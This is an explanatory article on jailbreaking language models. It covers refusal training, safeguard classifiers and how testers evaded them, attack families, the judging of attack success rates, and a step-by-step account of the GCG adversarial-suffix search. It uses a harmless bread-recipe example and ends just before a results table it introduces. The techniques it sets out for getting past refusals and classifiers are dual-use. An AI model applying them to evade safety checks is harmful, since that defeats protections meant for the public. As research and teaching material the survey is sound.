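# Jailbreaking language models by adversarial suffixes, semantic obfuscation and information overload

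## What a jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to 2007, when users of the first iPhone began breaking Apple's restrictions to install their own software. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media from its release, and researchers soon began to study them.

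*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak in terms of a prompt P that the model refuses. The attacker sends a modified prompt P′ instead, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The quality of that answer and the choice of judge (the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a success) are separate matters.

Real test requests concern topics such as weapons and fraud, but a bread recipe can stand in for them. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse the question "How do I bake a loaf of bread?"

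### Where refusals come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply y to an input x is therefore a product of single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

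A chat is the same process with some formatting. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual layout, in which the developer's system prompt sets out how the model should behave, the user's messages and the model's replies follow, and special tokens mark the boundaries. The model receives the conversation as one long sequence, and the developer's instructions, the user's question and the unfinished reply all influence the next token.

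On most hosted services, users control only their own messages. People who run a model on their own hardware can also write the first words of its reply, and a safety-trained model whose reply already begins with agreement tends to continue complying. Much jailbreak research relies on the fact that the opening words of a reply strongly influence the rest.

The model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers that people wrote. Then, in preference learning, people compare or score answers and an algorithm shifts the model towards the ones they preferred. Developers aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless includes refusing some requests. The part of this process that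 teaches refusal is called safety training.

A model trained to refuse requests for a bread recipe still has the recipe in its weights. Safety training makes the model more likely to open with an apology than with "First, mix the flour", at least for inputs that resemble the training examples. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model more likely to give the recipe than to refuse.

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a further kind of training for newer models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Earlier methods used the safety rules only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels, whereas OpenAI trains the model on the text of the rules. Its researchers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, show it the relevant rules alongside each prompt, and collect answers whose reasoning refers to them. They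 then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and answers, including the reasoning, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a second model with access to the rules scores the answers. In OpenAI's worked example, the o1 model receives a question in a simple letter-substitution cipher, decodes it in its chain of thought, writes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. This is a single transcript chosen by OpenAI, but the company also found o1 safer than GPT-4o and two rival models on a benchmark of jailbreak prompts.

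Traces of the older behaviour can survive this training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on safety reasoning from stronger ones, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. A significant share of the prompts that got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have written before the training, as measured by the average divergence between the old and new models' token probabilities. These models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's learn from their own, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Where the effect does hold, an attacker can improve the odds of getting an unsafe answer by repeating the prompt.

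### The classifiers around the model

Besides the model's own refusals, many hosted models now have safeguard classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described them at the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Anthropic's product line illustrates this separation. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access.

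Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers run on every request to the Fable models. They can stop a reply before it starts or partway through, and a less capable Claude model answers most blocked requests instead. The classifiers also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

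*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design from the same company. One classifier checks the input. A second checks the output as it is generated, estimating at every token the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. Both classifiers are trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The guarded system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%.

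The weakness of this arrangement is that neither classifier sees the whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that testers got through by scattering the pieces of a request across harmless material, or by having the model answer in substitute words that meant nothing without the question. Their replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It costs more to run, so they put a cheap screen in front that passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. In the final version the screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the target model's own internal activations, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability:

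p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, and w and b are the probe's learned values. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

An attack may get past one layer and be stopped by the other. A string of odd characters might get the model to answer the bread question but leave the question readable to a classifier. A cipher might hide the question from a weak classifier, but the model might then decode it and refuse. Getting past both can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of this sort to a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

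The outer layer is also quicker to change. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier aimed at that technique.

### What the attacker can see and do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output probabilities. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services also return token probabilities, which gives their users a level of access between the two. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model with downloadable weights, and people who run such a model privately don't have to attach a classifier to it. Attackers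 of closed models can still use white-box methods by developing an attack on an open model and hoping it transfers, meaning that it also works on a target it was not built for.

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behaviour. A defence that stops every published jailbreak may therefore still fail against someone who spends a week probing it. Studies differ in how strictly they use the word "adaptive". The "adaptive attack" of Wei and colleagues counts a request as broken if any one of 28 ready-made attacks works on it, a much looser standard than revising an attack after each refusal.

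Attacks also differ in how many requests they work on. Some get an answer to a single request and have to be redone for the next. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues care most about this kind because a novice attempting a complex and dangerous process needs many detailed answers and cannot check any of them, so one answer is of little use. Thresholds vary between papers. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries, while Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability once it answers more than five of eight target questions in enough detail.

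Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas in prompt injection an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for that user. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, illustrate what they call agent jailbreaking with a shopping assistant that adds ten bananas because of an attacker's interference when a user asks for twenty apples. Safety training does not forbid adding bananas to an order, so the example fits prompt injection better. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, also blur the two terms by naming them as separate problems and then listing prompt injection as a jailbreaking strategy.

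### Three families of attack

An adversarial suffix attack keeps the request, such as "How do I bake a loaf of bread?", word for word and adds a string of tokens after it. An algorithm selects these tokens, which are usually unreadable, because they raise the probability of a compliant reply. Mao and colleagues write the general problem as x* = argmax P(M(x) = y), where x* is the input that makes the model M most likely to produce a chosen output y. In the original white-box form, the algorithm uses gradients to guide its search. Attackers often don't know why the string works, and they don't need to know in order to use it.

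Semantic obfuscation changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. The bread question might be written in a language with little training data, in a cipher, as a question about the past, or as a poem. Another language model can do the rewriting and try again when the target refuses. These attacks work only if the target is capable enough to recover the meaning. If it can't read a cipher, for example, it produces nonsense.

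Attacks by information overload add a lot of other material to the bread question. They may put it in dense academic prose, after hundreds of sample dialogues, or among unrelated tasks and long puzzles. The name comes from the hypothesis that dense or long input weakens refusals, but an attack can work even if the hypothesis is wrong about why. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, calls one version of this hypothesis attention dilution. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The paper describes dilution with two ratios, either of which an attack may try to make large: the length of the full prompt to that of the original request, and the attention given to distracting material to that given to the harmful part.

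Published surveys cut the field up in other ways. Peng and colleagues have six families, which they sort by how an attack comes into being, and Chen and colleagues have seven kinds of attack on text models. Peláez-González and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, sort by the weakness that an attack exploits, yet the two groups disagree about what the weaknesses are. The same three techniques end up in quite different places:

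| Survey | Suffix found with gradients | Request in a cipher | Harmful examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Optimisation-based | Human-crafted | Human-crafted |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Lack of robustness | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives |
| Zhou and colleagues | Learned behaviour patterns; dependence on the reply's opening | Unfamiliar input; attention dilution | Learned behaviour patterns; attention dilution |

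Many attacks fit more than one category under any classification scheme. A dense academic rewrite of the bread question, for example, is both obfuscation and overload. Zhou and colleagues assigned more than one weakness to most of the 43 methods they labelled, and Mao and colleagues complain that earlier surveys lack a clear way to classify hybrids.

### Two explanations of why safety training fails

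Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and most later accounts start from them. The first is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two objectives conflict with refusal. For example, the prompt can make a harmful request and ask the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Following that instruction looks harmless, but once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

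In a test of GPT-4 on 32 harmful prompts, requiring the model to begin its reply with a particular opening succeeded as a jailbreak on 22% of them. The success rate was 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Telling the model to avoid the usual language of refusal worked on 25% of the prompts, and reversing those instructions worked on none.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can be able to use kinds of text in which it never learned to refuse. The example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read and write Base64, and an attack that encoded both the request and the reply in it succeeded on 34% of the prompts. The same attack worked on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model mostly failed to understand the inputs.

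Attacks that combined the two causes worked best, and the strongest succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because its training had targeted them, but for every prompt, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. These models are long out of date, so the rates don't describe any model now in use. The comparisons between attacks hold up better because each changes only one feature of an attack, but the researchers could not inspect either company's training data, and they call their confirmation indirect.

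They also argued that making models larger would not fix either problem. The training objective of InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, rewards preferred answers but also penalises drift from the earlier model and includes a term for predicting ordinary text, so the trade-off is part of the objective. Larger models also have more abilities that safety training must cover. Their proposed remedy was "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot flag harmful text encoded in it.

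Later work supports this in part. In the o1 transcript, the model uses for safety the same ability that the attacker hoped to exploit. A linear probe partly avoids the parity problem because it reads the capable model's own activations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining attacks that a model resists individually, hypothesising that safety training did not cover the combination.

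Mismatched generalisation fits semantic obfuscation best, especially ciphers and rare languages. Rewording that relies on persuasion or role play has more to do with competing objectives. Information overload falls under both. Wei and colleagues classify long runs of distracting instructions as mismatched generalisation, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify harmful examples in the prompt as competing objectives.

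Adversarial suffixes are hard to assign to a single cause. The search for a suffix usually aims to make the model begin its reply agreeably, which exploits competing objectives, but the suffix itself looks like nothing in the safety data. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause for suffixes, lack of robustness, which means that a small change to the input can flip the output where safety training has too few examples. This describes what a suffix does more than it explains why it works.

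## How a successful jailbreak is counted

Most papers on jailbreaking report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack worked. A judge decides whether each reply counts. In most studies the judge is a program, because it is slow and expensive to have people read thousands of replies. Many attacks also get several tries at each request, and the usual rule counts the request as a success if any one of the replies passes. For n requests with up to K replies each, the rate is

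ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the model's reply on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The 1 before the bracket means "count one if the condition inside is true, and zero otherwise". When K is 100, a model that refuses the bread question 99 times and answers it once counts as jailbroken on that request.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the result depends on J and K. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts. Three judges scored the replies. Keyword matching counts a success whenever a reply contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. The second judge is a classifier that learned to score risk from people's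 preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which grades each reply by the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
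| Rewording by an attacker model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewording by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Suffix found with gradients (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Prompts from a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt (ICA) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
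| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first by keyword matching and by the classifier. Under the StrongREJECT instructions it ranks last, below sending the request with no attack. This is probably because the model often translated the request back into English instead of answering it, which the researchers found in 31 of the 50 final Vicuna replies they read. For example, a question about baking bread sent in Zulu would have come back as "How do you bake a loaf of bread?", which contains no refusal phrase and no recipe.

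Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this result when they created the StrongREJECT benchmark, and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024).

The rest of the table is harder to interpret. Nested fiction scores 0% with the classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT instructions, so the classifier isn't always the more lenient judge. The researchers had no independent human labels for these replies, so we can't tell which judge is wrong when the two disagree. Persuasion's first place in the last column is also a little suspect, because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and graded the replies.

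### What the judges measure

Under StrongREJECT, the judge decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) and rates how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

A refusal to answer the bread question has r = 1 and scores 0. The reply "Mix some flour and water, then bake it" might get s = 2 and c = 3, for a score of 3/8, or 0.375. A recipe with weights, rising times and an oven temperature might get s = 5 and c = 4, for 7/8, or 0.875. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so only the full recipe succeeds. The judge is instructed to treat a reply with no specific, helpful information as a refusal, so a reply that only translates the question should score 0.

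Souly and colleagues checked this method against human ratings. Five labellers rated 1,361 replies to prompts from 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than the labellers did, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. Keyword matching also tended to rank the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

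In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026), who had built none of the judges, tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five need a general-purpose language model to grade replies, and Mu gave all five the same one so that any differences among them would come from the method. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained specifically for this task.

JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, performed best. For a request about baking bread, the sub-questions might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the baking time. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench reached 88.3% on the first set. False positives matter most here because they inflate an attack's success rate. JADES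 had the lowest false-positive rate, counting 5.8% of the failed replies in the first set and 3.9% in the second as successes.

Accuracy overstates how well judges do on the second set, because only 73 of its 330 replies were real successes and a judge that called every reply a failure would score 78%. F1 is a stricter measure that combines the share of a judge's "successes" that are real with the share of real successes it finds. JADES scored 89.3% on F1, StrongREJECT 85.0%, and JailbreakBench, a judge that gives one overall verdict, 69.6%. The first set may favour JADES, since the same paper introduced both. But JADES also led on the second set, ahead of JailMeter, the judge introduced in the same paper as that set.

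Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 6,642 human labels, with four judges averaging only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the choice of replies. Schwinn and colleagues collected labels only for replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges easily get right. They then balanced the sample so that half the replies were harmful. Their accuracy figures therefore describe hard cases, but such cases are common in this kind of research, since people judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) to be harmful.

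Judges can also miss real successes. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used a short prompt to have three small general-purpose models grade 596 labelled replies. The models identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful replies they had judged correctly reversed 39% to 88% of those verdicts. The HarmBench classifier identified 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless.

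If a judge made the same errors on every model and attack, comparisons would suffer less. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose two models both give in half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If its mistakes on one model are mostly false alarms and its mistakes on the other are mostly misses, it can report 60% for the first and 46% for the second. The first model then looks less safe when it isn't.

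### How many attempts the attack gets

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 90 this is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.40 = 0.60

An attack that works once in a hundred tries can therefore have a reported success rate of about 60%, or 98% with 400 tries.

The formula describes one request, but some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If half of them never work and the other half work on 2% of tries, the average p is still 0.01, but the success rate after 90 tries is about 42% and can never pass 50%. The formula also doesn't fit attacks that are adjusted after each refusal, since later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

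Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attacks different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for their own method, which varies the settings used to generate replies, and 31% for the gradient-based suffix attack GCG. Their method picked the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got one reply, so the two rates measure different things and don't show which attack is stronger.

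Repeating an unmodified request can also work surprisingly often. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The judge marked at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, and many stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that some elaborate attacks gain little over repetition.

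Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2-7B at an ordinary temperature, their software's default. On a single try, none of the 50 unmodified requests succeeded according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT instructions. In an informal manual review, it was about 42%. A refusal on the first try was therefore weak evidence that this model would keep refusing, though the increase in success rate depended heavily on the judge.

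Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and those errors are independent, it will count the attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues saw this kind of inflation with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, because one flagged reply from such an attack is weak evidence of a real success.

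Changing the number of replies each method is allowed can also reverse a ranking. In the original test by Nguyen and colleagues, rewording by the target model beat nested fiction on Vicuna by 64% to 32%, but rewording had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while nested fiction had one reply. When the researchers allowed both at most five replies, nested fiction won by 66% to 16%. This change also cut rewording from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

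### The jailbreak tax

A reply can be specific and convincing but wrong. Checking the answers to many harmful requests takes an expert, and researchers rarely have an unrestricted version of the model to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used system prompts or fine-tuning to stop Llama 3.1 models from answering maths or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

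The researchers could not alter Claude 3.5 Haiku's training, so they reworded school maths problems around harmful subjects, for example by replacing apples with bombs, and the model's existing safety training led it to refuse. Because the rewording itself might have made the problems harder, they also reworded them around harmless oddities such as unicorns as a control, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

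The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusal training

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax. For Claude, the baseline was its accuracy on the unicorn problems.

Across eight attacks, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. With PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy on school maths, which would take it from solving about 94% of the problems to about 8%. Filling the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy only a little, but on the biology questions it got an answer less than 20% of the time. The experiments showed no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude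 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack called TAP each got answers to over 99% of the problems, yet jailbreaks lowered accuracy by as much as 26%.

The loss doesn't seem to come from the refusal training. When the researchers countered the system prompt with another instruction in the same place, the 70B model answered as well as before. Some of the loss under PAIR could come from the rewriting garbling the question, although the researchers told the attacker model to change only the text around it.

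Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that among newer Claude models, the more capable ones lost less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions, with ten ways of asking for the answer, and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

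The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't. The tax was also higher on questions that need reasoning. It averaged 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. The tax seems to be shrinking as models improve, and developers can't count on it to make a jailbroken model useless, at least for questions that mostly need recall.

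### What to ask of a reported rate

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it. A judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may be inaccurate on the odd replies that a particular attack produces, so the best papers check the judge against human labels for that attack. If the attack used the same judge to guide its search, the search may have found replies that fool the judge.

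An attack that gets 50 replies per request is best compared with 50 replies to the unmodified request at the same temperature. The effort may still differ, because some attacks also need thousands of gradient calculations or calls to other models.

The count also depends on which requests are tested. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions, and that other collections include questions that models readily answer without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts in another set asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts on political activities in that set, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. When a model answers such prompts, the attack is credited with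 a success even though there was no refusal to overcome.

Finally, a success rate applies only to the model version and settings tested. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate of a single try on Llama 2 stayed near 20% across most temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that different settings of the same attack succeed on different requests, so a developer who blocks only the best-scoring version leaves some of those requests vulnerable. For hosted models, a reader also needs to know whether the safeguard classifiers were on.

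## Gradient-based suffixes: the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to find them by automatic search had largely failed on safety-trained chat models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a search that worked, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends 20 tokens to the request and changes them one at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search needs the model's weights, but the finished suffix is just text, and some suffixes found on small open models also worked on ChatGPT and other hosted systems, which surprised the researchers.

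### The target and the loss

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing to the request. If the request were for a bread recipe, the target would be "Sure, here is how to bake a loaf of bread". A model that has started this way usually goes on to answer. They didn't target a full answer, such as one particular recipe, because a request has many good answers and the model may be unlikely to write the one the attacker picked. A suffix tuned to one recipe would also be useless for other requests.

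The target opening repeats the request because a search that targeted only the word "Sure" might find a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

GCG measures its progress with a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target opening. For an opening with tokens t₁ to t_H,

L = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request, suffix) = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | request, suffix, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

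The loss is 0 when the model is certain to write the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of about 2.3. The loss doesn't have to reach 0 for the attack to work. If the model gives each token of a ten-token opening a probability of 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.35 and a loss of about 1.05. Software that always picks the most likely token will still produce that opening.

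### One step of the search

A 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token changes when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist.

A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model then does ordinary arithmetic on these numbers, so the attacker can calculate how the loss would respond to a tiny change in any of them. Write gᵢ(v) for the gradient that belongs to token v at position i. The estimated effect of replacing token u with token v at that position is

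ΔL ≈ gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(u)

In the original experiments, each step went as follows:

1. Compute the gradients for every vocabulary token at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered prompts and compute the actual loss.
5. Keep the altered prompt with the lowest loss and start again from there.

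The fourth step is necessary because the estimate from the gradient can be badly wrong. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap moves the 1 all the way from one token's place to another's.

Here is one step with invented numbers. The suffix has three tokens, A, B and C, and the target is the single word "Sure", which currently has a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 2.3. GCG shortlists two replacements at each position and draws four of the six possible swaps:

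| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual loss | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| A → E | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| B → F | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| C → G | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 |

A → D has the best gradient score, but that swap raises the loss. B → F gives the lowest actual loss, so the suffix becomes A, F, C and the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Three more steps of the same size would bring the loss to 0.7 and the probability to about 0.50.

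The search is greedy because it takes the best available swap at each step without considering later steps. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the new suffix has a lower loss than the one it replaces, so the loss sometimes goes up. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps and kept the suffix with the lowest loss.

Most of these ideas came from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. GCG considers every position at once. In tests of making Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%, with the same number of candidates per step.

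GCG may depend less on gradients than its name suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts GCG to prompt injection and compares it with a version that proposes replacement tokens at random. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Both versions still compute the loss of each candidate and keep the best, and this step seems to account for much of the attack's success. The experiment covered only two groups of agent tasks, but Hofer and colleagues point to a similar finding for jailbreaks.

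The end of the prompt is also not necessarily the best place for the extra tokens. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at each possible position in turn in 50 harmful requests, running 100 steps of GCG on Llama 2-7B for each position. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. Their attack first estimates which positions are vulnerable, then spreads its tokens among them. This raised success rates by 14% on average across several attacks related to GCG.

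### Why images are easier to attack

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers with gradients for a decade before GCG. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can nudge every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates and still have a valid image. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) write in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image model.

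Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "flour" to "water". But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Zou and colleagues found it easy to attack a model by adjusting the embeddings directly. The adjusted numbers usually don't match any real token, though, and a public chatbot accepts only text. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to suggest real tokens, which it then tests.

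Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models. They count 513,000 model evaluations for one suffix optimised on two models. This matches the algorithm, since 500 steps with 512 candidates on two models require 512,000 evaluations, and the gradient computations add another 1,000.

### One suffix for many requests and models

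To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over several requests and, for some suffixes, over several models:

L_total(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(requestⱼ, s)

Each request has its own target opening, and all of them share the suffix s. The algorithm adds the gradients after limiting the size of each one so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and includes the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with the full set. Adding gradients across models is straightforward only if the models use the same tokenizer, as the different sizes of Vicuna do.

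The table gives success rates on the two models the researchers attacked directly. In the first row, an attack succeeds if the model outputs an exact string, and in the others, if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply.

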